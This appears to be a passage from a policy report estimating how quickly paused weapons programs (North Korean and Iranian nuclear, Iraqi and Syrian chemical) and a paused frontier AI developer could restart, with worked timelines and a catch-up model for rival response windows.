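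North Korea took much longer to restart its reactor than its reprocessing plant. It expelled the inspectors again in April 2009, announced later that month that reprocessing had resumed, and subsequently said that it had finished by the end of August. That gave it more plutonium in under five months, because the spent fuel had again stayed in the country. The reactor remained off until the summer of 2013. Most of that delay was apparently by choice, since satellite images showed signs of operation about five months after North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor. It never rebuilt the cooling tower, and instead cooled the reactor with a different system that drew water from the nearby river.

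North Korea had also found another way to make bomb material. In November 2010 it showed Hecker a new enrichment plant with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges, installed in a building of the disabled fuel factory. Crews had fitted it out in about a year and a half, far too quickly for a country starting from nothing. An estimate of breakout time based on the damage to the reactor would have missed the enrichment route.

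### How Iran's year was calculated

Iran had no nuclear weapons to dismantle in 2015, so its deal with six world powers limited how fast it could make the material for one. The governments aimed for a breakout time of at least a year, up from the two or three months they estimated before the deal.

A simplified calculation shows where both figures come from. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which account for both the amount of uranium and how much it is enriched. Making 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 4,300 units when starting from natural uranium. Starting from uranium already enriched to 3.67 per cent, the level used in power stations, takes only about 1,300, because most of the work lies in the early stages. Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, did roughly 0.8 units a year.

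| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium | About 10,200 | 5,060 |
| Work they can do in a year | About 8,200 units | About 4,000 units |
| Low-enriched uranium in stock | Enough for several bombs | Enough for about a quarter of one |
| Work still needed for one bomb | About 1,300 units | About 3,500 units |
| Time at full speed | About 2 months | About 10 months |

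Adding the time to rearrange the machines brings the results close to the official estimates. More detailed modelling by American national laboratories also considered whether Iran could bring other centrifuges back into use. The table shows that the two main limits reinforced each other. Halving the number of centrifuges would only have doubled the original breakout time of two months. Most of the increase came from the smaller stockpile, which would have forced Iran to do most of the enrichment from the beginning.

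The steps behind these limits varied in how hard they were to undo. Iran took about 13,000 centrifuges out of service but stored them under seal at Natanz, its main enrichment site, so it could bring them back without making new ones. It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, beyond its reach. At Arak, where an unfinished reactor could have produced plutonium, engineers removed the core vessel and filled it with concrete. In 2019, however, Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that Iran had secretly bought a spare set of the core's tubes, so even this step may have been easier to reverse than it looked.

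The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in July 2019. By February 2020 Iran had about a tonne of low-enriched uranium, enough for one bomb if enriched further. It had taken about eight months to replace the first bomb's worth of the material it had shipped abroad. The warning from Cliff and colleagues about closing a plant but keeping the stockpile seems to apply in reverse too, since removing a stockpile gains less than a year if the plant keeps running.

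Iran began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021, about a month after its parliament ordered it, and to 60 per cent that April. The one-week estimate of March 2022 came 32 months after the first breach. Iran could probably have gone faster, because it raised its output in announced stages, mostly to put pressure on other governments. The 32 months are therefore an upper limit on the time it needed to reverse the limits on its program.

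On the eve of the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Uranium at that level has already had about 99 per cent of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade, and the stockpile would have been enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The strikes wrecked the main enrichment plants, and inspectors could no longer check where the uranium was. By 2026, breakout time could no longer be calculated as before, because the number of working centrifuges and the amount of uranium Iran could get to were both unknown. Breakout could still take only weeks if Iran had even one hidden centrifuge hall, but it would take longer if Iran had to build one first.

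### How far the cases support "years"

| Degree of stopping | Case | Time to undo | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | North Korea, 1994–2002 | 2 months to run the reactor, 6 to extract the plutonium | Observed, partly on North Korea's word |
| Disablement | North Korea, 2007–2008 | Under 5 months to extract more plutonium, about 5 to restart the reactor once announced | Observed, partly on North Korea's word |
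| Limits, with most of the stockpile removed | Iran, 2015 | 8 months to replace one bomb's worth of low-enriched uranium, 32 to reach a one-week breakout time | Observed, but Iran was not hurrying |
| Dismantlement, uranium kept | South Africa | 1 to 3 years to a crude device | Estimated from the program's history |
| Dismantlement, uranium and enrichment gone | South Africa, hypothetical | 4 to 9 years to a crude device | Estimated from the program's history |

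A nuclear weapons program that has lost both its bomb material and the means to make more would probably take years to rebuild. No state has ever rebuilt from that position, so this estimate is based on how long the first attempt took. South Africa, the standard example of a country that gave up the bomb, kept its uranium and may be only a year or two from a crude device. The North Korean and Iranian figures mostly cover only the time needed to get bomb material or a working plant, and a weapon would have taken longer. Even so, one frozen reactor was running again within two months after eight years idle, much closer to the weeks expected of a paused AI developer than to the years expected of a disarmed state.

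## Estimate how long a closed chemical weapons plant would take to reopen

The claim that a dismantled program takes years to rebuild is harder to defend for chemical weapons than for nuclear weapons, which need uranium or plutonium that few plants can make. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that most of the equipment for making chemical weapons has legitimate industrial uses, that companies sell many of the basic ingredients for ordinary purposes, and that chemists and chemical engineers are widely available. There were also hundreds of times as many civilian chemical plants as nuclear ones, and no highly reliable technology could detect from outside a plant that it was making a chemical agent, the toxic substance in the weapon. A state could therefore demolish its weapons plant and still have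 other places to resume production.

### From closure to destruction

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned chemical weapons and the plants that make them since 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Its *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* sets out the rules for plants, under which each one goes through all three degrees of stopping.

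| What the state must do | Deadline after joining | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all work except closing the plant | Immediately | Freeze |
| Disconnect equipment, block supplies of chemicals and power, cut routes for heavy transport | 90 days | Disablement |
| Start destroying the plant | 1 year | Dismantlement |
| Finish destroying it | 5 years, or 10 if it made the most tightly controlled agents | Dismantlement |

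While a plant is closed, its staff may do routine safety repairs but may not replace any process equipment. Inspectors fit seals, can visit up to four times a year at 48 hours' notice, and choose which items to check. The visits are meant to detect any renewed production. Closure alone probably adds little to the time a restart would take, since the equipment is still there.

The rules for destruction are much stricter. Crews must destroy the buildings and all the equipment, including ordinary chemical industry equipment. States with a lot of capacity to make the most tightly controlled agents must destroy whatever exceeds an agreed level in equal instalments over the first eight years, so that no state disarms while a rival still has a much larger industry. Once inspectors confirm that every item on the list is gone, they remove their instruments and end their regular checks on the plant.

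The Convention also lets a state temporarily convert a weapons plant into one that destroys weapons, but only if reactivating it for production would take at least as long as reactivating a closed plant. Because the rule doesn't set a number of months, inspectors only have to compare two plants, which is easier than predicting how long either would take to reactivate.

### Conversion to civilian work

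Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can ask to convert a plant to peaceful use instead of destroying it. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, 14 states declared 97 production plants. They destroyed 74 and converted 23, and seven of the converted plants were still under OPCW monitoring.

To convert a plant, the state must destroy all its specialised equipment and remove any building features that distinguish it from an ordinary factory. It must also explain how it will prevent a "standby chemical weapons production capability". The converted plant may not make or use any chemical on the Convention's two most restrictive lists. It may not make other highly toxic chemicals either, unless the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, decides this would be safe. For ten years after the conversion, inspectors can enter at any time, see every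 area and take samples. The Council then decides what monitoring should continue.

A converted plant keeps its site, power supply and much of its ordinary equipment, so reopening it would probably take less time than rebuilding a demolished one. Inspectors' access partly offsets this, because a government that tried to reinstall the specialised equipment would risk discovery. An AI data centre that switches from training models to serving customers keeps even more of what it needs to switch back, including the fast links between its chips, and inspectors have no comparable right to enter it.

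### Starting again in an ordinary factory

A government that wanted chemical weapons again might convert another chemical plant instead of reopening its old one. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that companies or governments could convert certain multipurpose chemical plants to make nerve agents in "a matter of weeks or months". That estimate applies to plants that can already make closely related products. The office noted that most commercial pesticide plants lack the ingredients, equipment and safety procedures needed to make nerve agents. It described converting commercial plants in general as feasible but not trivial.

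The estimate also covers only the time needed to produce the agent. The state would still have to design working munitions, fill them, and match them to a missile, aircraft or gun. If it had kept old designs or empty shells, it could do some of this while converting the factory. Otherwise, a first usable weapon could take considerably longer than a first batch of agent.

Destroying a weapons plant delays a state less if it has a large civilian chemical industry, because it can convert a civilian plant instead of rebuilding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing the old plant would take four years and converting a suitable civilian one would take six months. The state could then make the agent in six months, however thoroughly it demolished the old plant. Destruction adds more time in a country with little chemical industry, where the government would have to build a new plant or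 import the equipment.

### Iraq's two estimates

Iraq had a large chemical weapons program until the Gulf War of 1991. Bombing wrecked much of it, United Nations inspectors supervised the destruction of more, and sanctions held back the civilian chemical industry. After the American-led invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned its former officials. The group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably made none since. It also considered how quickly Iraq could have resumed production.

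| Agent | Time to large quantities | Who made the estimate | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustard | 3 to 6 months | The Survey Group | The chemicals, factories and scientists Iraq had in 2003 |
| Nerve agent | Within 2 years | A former Iraqi expert | Iraq could import key ingredients |

The mustard estimate is better supported than the nerve agent estimate, which came from one person. The group based the mustard estimate on interviews and its own survey of Iraq's chemicals and factories. It acknowledged that many of the officials it questioned feared prosecution and had reason to withhold information.

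Both estimates describe the same country with the same experts and industry. Nerve agents are harder to make than mustard, but access to ingredients probably explains much of the difference. Iraq had to import the ingredients for nerve agents, and the group found no credible sign that it had tried to buy large quantities. Before the war, British intelligence had given much shorter times, weeks for mustard and months for nerve agents, because it assumed Iraq had hidden stocks of ingredients. A rival that wrongly assumes a hidden stock can easily estimate weeks instead of months.

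Researchers, production managers and weapons specialists from Iraq's old chemical weapons program still had jobs in its chemical industry, which kept much of their knowledge in use. The government also tried to preserve its nuclear expertise by giving scientists related work and pay rises and by stopping them from leaving the country, but the Survey Group found that Iraq's ability to rebuild its nuclear program decayed steadily after 1991. The chemical weapons experts could adapt civilian factories, but Iraq had no comparable civilian industry in which to make bomb material.

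United Nations monitoring could have inadvertently helped Iraq restart weapons work. To satisfy the inspectors, Iraq set up a national system to track equipment with both civilian and military uses. The government therefore knew where all of this equipment was and could have diverted it quickly.

Yet Iraq did not restart production. The inspectors left in 1998 and did not return until late 2002, and the Survey Group found no credible evidence that Iraq resumed production in their absence. Saddam Hussein was interested in restarting, and The Washington Times (2005) reports that he asked his specialists how long it would take. But above all he wanted the sanctions lifted, and the discovery of a weapons program would have ruined his chances of that. Fear of prolonging the sanctions seems to have restrained him more than the inspectors' presence, though the two are hard to separate because inspectors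 could always come back.

### What Syria did not declare

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a chemical attack killed many civilians in Ghouta, near Damascus. Within weeks it had destroyed all its declared production and mixing plants or made them inoperable, according to Reuters' *Syria has destroyed chemical production facilities* (2013). Inspectors had visited 21 of 23 sites. The other two were too dangerous to reach, but Syria had already moved the equipment from them to places the inspectors had seen. The OPCW said in a document quoted by The Express Tribune that it had verified the destruction of "all declared critical production/mixing/filling equipment".

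A government can break a chemical weapons agreement by rebuilding a plant it has declared, or by keeping weapons and equipment that it never declared. Rebuilding takes time, and inspectors who know the site have some chance of noticing. A government with undeclared weapons in storage doesn't need to rebuild anything, so its breakout time may be close to zero even if its declared plants have been destroyed.

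Inspectors do not appear to have reported that Syria rebuilt any declared plant, but they gathered evidence of an undeclared capability for more than a decade. From 2014, the OPCW could not confirm that Syria's declaration was accurate and complete. In June 2025, 19 of the 26 problems inspectors had raised were still unresolved, and some concerned possible undeclared agents and munitions, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

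Inspectors made a breakthrough only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government gave them documents and access to sites. By March 2026 the OPCW had begun a full inventory of the program's sites, equipment and munitions (OPCW, 2026). In May, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several locations (Fine Day Radio, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*). The OPCW suspected that Syria had about 100 sites beyond those it declared in 2013. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta*, 2026). By June the new government had helped with 32 inspection visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. France's delegate told the UN Security Council that the finds were "only just beginning to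 reveal" the hidden program. Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly.

Syria's relations with the OPCW have since improved. In July the other members restored the voting rights they had suspended in 2021 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). On 24 November the head of the OPCW praised Syria's cooperation (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

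The finds show that Assad's government kept weapons it had promised to give up. It is not yet clear how much new agent it could have made after 2014, because a stored bomb could date from before the declaration. Still, an estimate of Syria's breakout time based on the list of destroyed plants would have been badly wrong. The same caution applies worldwide, since the OPCW has confirmed only that all *declared* stockpiles were destroyed, and it still treats preventing the return of chemical weapons as a priority.

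### Which loss caused the delay

| Case | Time to resume | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons plant destroyed under the Convention | No official estimate | Lost equipment and buildings |
| Weapons plant converted to civilian work | No official estimate | Lost specialised equipment, with inspectors likely to notice its return |
| Suitable commercial plant | Weeks or months to nerve agent | Changing over the equipment |
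| Iraq, mustard | 3 to 6 months to large quantities | Equipment, since no plant was set up for the work |
| Iraq, nerve agent | Up to 2 years to large quantities | Missing ingredients |
| Syria, declared plants | No reported rebuilding | Lost equipment |
| Syria, undeclared weapons | Possibly none | Nothing, if the weapons still worked |

The loss of specialists was not the main obstacle in any of these cases. Iraq kept its specialists, and many of the general skills are common in civilian industry. A country that had lost both its specialists and its chemical industry might take much longer, but neither Iraq nor Syria was in that position.

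Inspectors add little to the time the engineering takes, but they make a restart riskier. Iraq could probably have resumed making mustard within six months, but that risk and the prospect of continued sanctions helped keep it from doing so. A rival that relied on the technical estimate alone would have expected Iraq to resume much sooner than it was willing to. The inspectors' list would also have misled a rival of Syria, because it omitted weapons that already existed.

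Only the estimate for Iraqi nerve agent comes close to supporting "years to rebuild", and it depends on one expert's opinion and on Iraq having to buy ingredients abroad. A few months is a better estimate of how long a country would need to make the agent if it keeps its experts, a working chemical industry and access to ingredients, even if every plant it declared has been demolished.

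## Estimate how soon a paused AI developer could restart

"Back within weeks" is a good estimate of when a paused AI developer could be training models at its old pace again. Finishing a new model would probably take months, and catching up with the world's best models could take longer if rivals never paused.

### Getting the chips back

To restart, a paused developer would first move chips from customer work back to training, and some firms already make similar moves every day. Runway, which makes video-generation models, lends spare chips to its researchers overnight and takes them back before the morning peak. Moving one machine takes 20 to 60 minutes, according to *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek also shifts chips to research and training at night, according to its account in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*.

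Assembling enough chips for a frontier training run is harder. Runway uses the borrowed machines only for jobs it can interrupt. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Chips scattered across several data centres could not easily replace that cluster.

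The developer would also have to take capacity away from paying customers. OpenAI moved chips the other way, from research to customers, in March 2025, when demand for a new image generator exceeded its capacity. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said this had meant "sacrificing the future for the present", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. But a pause might free more chips than customers could use, and any left idle would be available immediately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for customers.

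### Reloading the model and reassembling the team

Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model so that they can resume after a fault. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports restart times at the company behind TikTok. On 16,384 GPUs, stopping a job, reallocating all the machines and starting again took about 13 minutes. Restarting took about one minute when engineers only changed the code and left the machines in place. Restarts are common, and one job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days.

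Those machines had been training moments earlier. After three months of other work, some would have faults or different software. Wan and colleagues describe one case in which engineers needed more than eight hours of testing to find a machine that was making errors without any warning. A week to test and reconnect a large cluster therefore seems more realistic than 13 minutes, but this is a judgement, not a measurement.

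No developer seems to have published how long it takes to reassemble a training team. In a freeze the staff are still on the payroll, so two weeks seems enough for them to hand over their temporary work and catch up with changes to the code. If they know when the pause will end, they can do much of this beforehand. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers could spend the last part of a fixed-term agreement preparing to speed up.

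### Training and testing a new model

Pretraining takes much longer than any of these steps. Meta pretrained Llama 3 in 54 days, and Wan and colleagues describe two ByteDance runs on 9,600 GPUs that lasted one month and three months. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 40 per cent a year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that started later could use better chips and methods, and it expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. If the trend has held, a frontier run in late 2026 would last seven or eight months.

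A pretrained model still has to go through reinforcement learning and testing. OpenAI reportedly finished pretraining GPT-5.5 around 24 March 2026 and released it on 23 April. A commenter in *GPT5.5 released*, a LessWrong discussion, doubted the March date because OpenAI would have had to rush the remaining work to an unprecedented degree. Before the release, OpenAI ran its full set of safety evaluations and collected feedback from nearly 200 partners, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). If the reported date is right, one month is probably close to the minimum time between pretraining and release for a model meant for the public. A finished model can also fail its tests, as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did in September 2026.

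The gap between releases is a poor guide to how long a model takes to make, because developers can work on several models at once. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, notes that GPT-5.5 came only six weeks after GPT-5.4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a better clue on 12 March 2026, when he said that OpenAI was training a model in Abilene, Texas, that he hoped would be the world's best. His statement is reported in *GPT-6*, a web page that collects his remarks. If he meant GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced on 3 September, training and testing took at least 25 weeks, but he may have meant GPT-5.5.

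### A three-month pause with everything kept

This estimate assumes that a frontier developer stops all its capability research for 13 weeks. It keeps its chips, weights, data, code and staff, and still receives the new chips it has ordered. The times in the table start from the day it decides to resume.

| Step | Waits for | Takes | Done by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move chips back from customers | – | 1 week | Week 1 | Inferred; one machine takes under an hour |
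| Test the cluster and reload saved work | Chips | 1 week | Week 2 | Inferred; reloading alone takes minutes |
| Bring the team back together | – | 2 weeks | Week 2 | Inferred |
| Pretrain a new model | Cluster, team | 16 weeks | Week 18 | Inferred; measured runs took 4 to 13 weeks, and the trend suggests over 30 |
| Reinforcement learning and testing | Pretrained model | 8 weeks | Week 26 | Inferred; GPT-5.5 may have taken 4 |

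A paused developer would take two weeks to restart and about six months to produce a new model. With a training run as short as Llama 3's and only a month of further work, the model would be ready by about week 14. With a run of seven or eight months, it would not be ready until about week 42.

The estimate also depends on how far the developer had got when the pause began. If it had already pretrained its next model, it would need only the last eight weeks of training and testing, and could finish by week 10. If it was halfway through pretraining, it could finish by week 18. A developer that wanted a powerful model only for its own use could also skip much of the testing, so its breakout time could be shorter than its time to a public release.

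Catching up with rivals is harder to predict. By the time the developer is back at full pace, its rivals will have had 15 weeks to move ahead. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on an index of model capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the developer would be about four points behind.

AI Impacts describes two extremes. If the developer resumes its old rate of progress, it stays four points behind permanently. If it can jump straight to where it would have been without the pause, it returns to the frontier with its first new model, in about week 26. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall between the two. For example, if the developer improved one and a half times as fast as its rivals, it would gain seven points a year on them and catch up around week 32.

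### Without the chips

A developer that had scrapped its chips could try to rent some. Cloud companies can often supply hundreds or a few thousand GPUs within days, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, but that is far short of the 100,000 used for GPT-6 Astra. Larger deals are possible if an owner has spare capacity. SpaceX, for example, rents out part of its data centres to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. With a deal like this, a developer might be training again within weeks.

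A paused developer that no longer had its GPUs would have to buy more. Epoch AI estimates that an order for tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year. If the developer had kept its buildings, it could prepare them while it waited. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that the hardware would cost about $30 billion per gigawatt of server power.

If the data centre were gone too, the time to restart would depend mainly on construction. Finke reports that the fastest build so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned one-gigawatt site should take 12 months. The four-month figure matches Colossus, which xAI built in 122 days to hold more than 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI puts the usual time for a project of that size at one to two years, and gives about 2.1 years for a gigawatt site. The time needed to equip a site can also vary widely. When Epoch AI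 estimates opening dates from satellite images, it allows 150 days from the completion of a roof to the start of operation, which is longer than xAI took for the whole project.

In the worked example, the developer would now have to wait for construction instead of spending a week moving chips. The restart time becomes 18 weeks if the developer matches the fastest build so far, 53 weeks if it matches the fastest planned gigawatt site, and 110 weeks if it builds a typical one. A new model would follow 24 weeks later in each case. A developer building a typical gigawatt site would need more than two and a half years to produce a new model, about as long as South Africa might need to build a crude bomb with the uranium it still has.

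### Without the weights

Erasing the weights would matter most to a developer that had already pretrained its next model. It would have to pretrain again, so the model would be ready in week 26 instead of week 10. Erasure would matter much less to a developer about to pretrain a new model from scratch, because it wouldn't start from the old weights. It would still lose the help of its older models during training. Axios reports that OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra.

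Repeating a known training run also costs much less than developing the original model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs for the models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other preparatory work. A developer that erased its weights but kept its records would not have to repeat all of that work.

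Better methods and data can then reduce the compute needed for the repeat run each year. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. After a three-month pause, a tenfold annual fall would cut the 16-week run to nine weeks on the same chips, with a likely range of six to 13 weeks. After a year, the run would take less than two weeks at the best guess and eight weeks at the slow end of the range. Reinforcement learning and testing would take additional time.

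Other estimates differ widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a twofold to sixfold fall in the compute requirement each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours a halt to frontier AI, estimates that the requirement halves every two months. All these estimates rely on limited data about past models, and developers often don't reveal how much compute they used.

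A paused developer might not benefit fully from other developers' progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that improvements shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient over the whole period it studied, while one developer could need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. If much of the progress consists of company secrets, a developer that has stopped its own research can't count on getting it from others.

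### Without the staff

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its CEO, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. The board agreed to reinstate him within five days, so nobody learned how quickly the team could have resumed work at Microsoft. But the move would have been unusually easy, because Microsoft already ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models.

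The episode shows how a pause at one firm could shift work elsewhere instead of stopping it. Staff who disagreed with the pause could join a rival, and California, where many of them work, generally does not enforce noncompete agreements. Their departure would delay the paused firm's restart and speed up the rival's work.

New laboratories give a rough idea of how long the firm would need to replace most of its team. Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and it released Grok 3, a model near the frontier, 19 months later. DeepSeek, also founded in July 2023, released its R1 model after 18 months. Both had advantages that a firm without most of its staff might lack, since xAI recruited experienced researchers and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that already had chips and engineers. But the firm would still have its chips, files and models.

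It therefore seems fair to estimate that a paused developer would need nine to 18 months to produce a new model and four to 12 months to return to full pace. Inexperienced staff would also use the chips less efficiently at first. During the two long ByteDance runs, engineers improved the code until the chips did 1.25 times as much useful work in one run and 1.58 times as much in the other. Without such improvements, the 16-week run in the example could take 20 to 25 weeks.

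| What is missing | Back at full pace | New model, trained from scratch | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 weeks | 26 weeks | Inferred from measured steps |
| Chips and data centre, fastest build so far | 18 weeks | 42 weeks | Observed build time, inferred training time |
| Chips and data centre, fastest planned gigawatt site | 53 weeks | 77 weeks | Planned build time, inferred training time |
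| Chips and data centre, typical gigawatt site | 110 weeks | 134 weeks | Estimated build time, inferred training time |
| Weights | 2 weeks | 26 weeks, or longer without help from older models | Inferred |
| Most of the staff | 4 to 12 months | 9 to 18 months | Inferred from new laboratories |

### After one year and after three

A longer pause barely changes how fast the developer can reload its files, but it can leave the developer's cluster too small for frontier work. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The table shows the effect of that growth if other developers kept going and the paused one bought no new chips.

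| | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' gain on the capability index | 3.5 points | 14 points | 42 points |
| Growth in the compute behind a frontier model | 1.5 times | 5 times | 125 times |
| Time to match that compute on the old chips, if it took 16 weeks before the pause | 24 weeks | 80 weeks | 38 years |

After a year, the developer could still resume work quickly, but it would need more chips to return to the frontier in reasonable time. After three years, its old cluster would be almost useless for returning to the frontier, and it would face the same construction times as a developer without chips. It would probably also have lost many of its staff. Restarting would plausibly take one to three months after a one-year pause and six to 12 months after a three-year pause. These are guesses, because no frontier developer has stopped for that long.

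If new chips keep arriving during the pause, however, they create a compute overhang that speeds up research after the restart. Gan assumes that a country's compute doubles every six months, and that quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the pace of progress. On those assumptions, staff returning from a one-year pause would advance twice as fast as they would have with the old chips, and eight times as fast after a three-year pause.

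The staff might not be able to use all of that compute straight away. AI Impacts points out that a very large training run would go better if the developer had done a run a tenth the size a year earlier. A developer returning after three years would have skipped several such steps, and might have to work up to the largest runs in stages.

### When a whole country pauses

A national pause avoids some of the difficulties a firm would face if it paused alone. Staff could not join a domestic rival to continue their work, and no domestic competitor would pull ahead. The first firm to resume at full pace would return to the domestic frontier almost immediately. Its position against foreign firms would depend on the country's lead, which Finke puts at about seven months for the United States over China. American firms might still be ahead after a three-month pause, but probably not after a year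 if Chinese firms had kept going.

The restart could be slower, because the government would have to lift its ban and every firm would want chips, power and contractors at the same time. Getting one permit might add only a few weeks, but passing a new law could take much longer than anything in the worked example. Some firms might avoid the wait by moving work abroad. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that many American AI companies already use foreign subsidiaries and contractors to get around regulations and taxes.

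If all the leading AI countries paused together, erasing weights would probably delay a restart longer, because fewer researchers would be finding cheaper ways to train models. Progress could slow further if the countries also stopped adding compute. In one model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), better algorithms stop raising capability once there isn't enough compute to use them.

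Restarting would take longest if those countries scrapped their chips and closed the factories that make them. Epoch AI estimates that a new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five years to build. Developers would then need to install the chips and train a model, so the whole process could take five to seven years. That is within the four to nine years South Africa might need if it had neither enriched uranium nor a plant to make it.

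## Work out how much time a rival has to respond

Suppose two countries agree to pause while one of them is a few months ahead. If the country behind secretly resumes, the leader has to notice, decide what to do and get its developers back to work before its rival catches up. The leader has at most the rival's catch-up time, which is how long the rival needs to reach the level at which the leader halted. The leader's response window is that time minus its own restart time. If inspectors find the breach within the window, the leader can restart while it is still ahead.

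Gan built a model to calculate how much time a rival has to respond and how long an agreement could rely on that window. The main result is that the window shrinks during a pause even if both sides comply.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In the model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. The follower also copies the leader, for instance by using methods the leader discovered or by training on answers from the leader's models. Copying closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G, the follower's speed is a + δG.

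When the leader halts, the gap shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, because there is less and less left to copy. The follower draws level after T months, where

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, and u = δG / a.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, the follower gets four times as much from copying.

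*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American firms halted. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, u must be about 3.9 and δ about 13 per cent a month. The table tracks China's catch-up, with the original gap set at 100 units.

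| Months after the halt | Gap left | Monthly gain from copying | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

A six-month lead here means that the follower would close the gap in six months at its starting speed of 16.7 units a month. Closing it takes twice as long because the follower gains less and less from copying.

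A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead for good if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which advances 3.4 units a month in this example. At that speed, though, the gap would shrink towards zero, and the leader would have almost no time to react if the follower sped up.

### What today's gaps imply

A shorter lead can cut the catch-up time by more than the change in its length suggests. If a and δ stay the same, a follower can hold steady three months behind only when the gap is 17 units and the leader is moving at about a third of its earlier pace. Then u is about 0.66, and the follower catches a halted leader in 3.8 months. If the gap had halved to 50 units instead, u would be about 2 and the catch-up time 8.2 months, but the follower's three-month gap behind a leader at full pace would have been widening before the halt.

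A rival that stays three months behind a leader at full pace must be better at research, at copying or at both. Its catch-up time depends on the mix of the two, as these results from Gan's formula show.

| Steady lead | No copying | Copying gives 40% of progress | Copying gives 80% of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 3.8 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.1 months | 8 months |
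| 6 months | 6 months | 7.7 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 8.9 months | 14 months |

Most published measurements of the gap compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists gaps of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning in September and six to seven months in cyberattack and defence in October. Britain's AI Security Institute found four to seven months for cyber skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

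The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but only four to six months on tests with public questions, which developers can prepare for.

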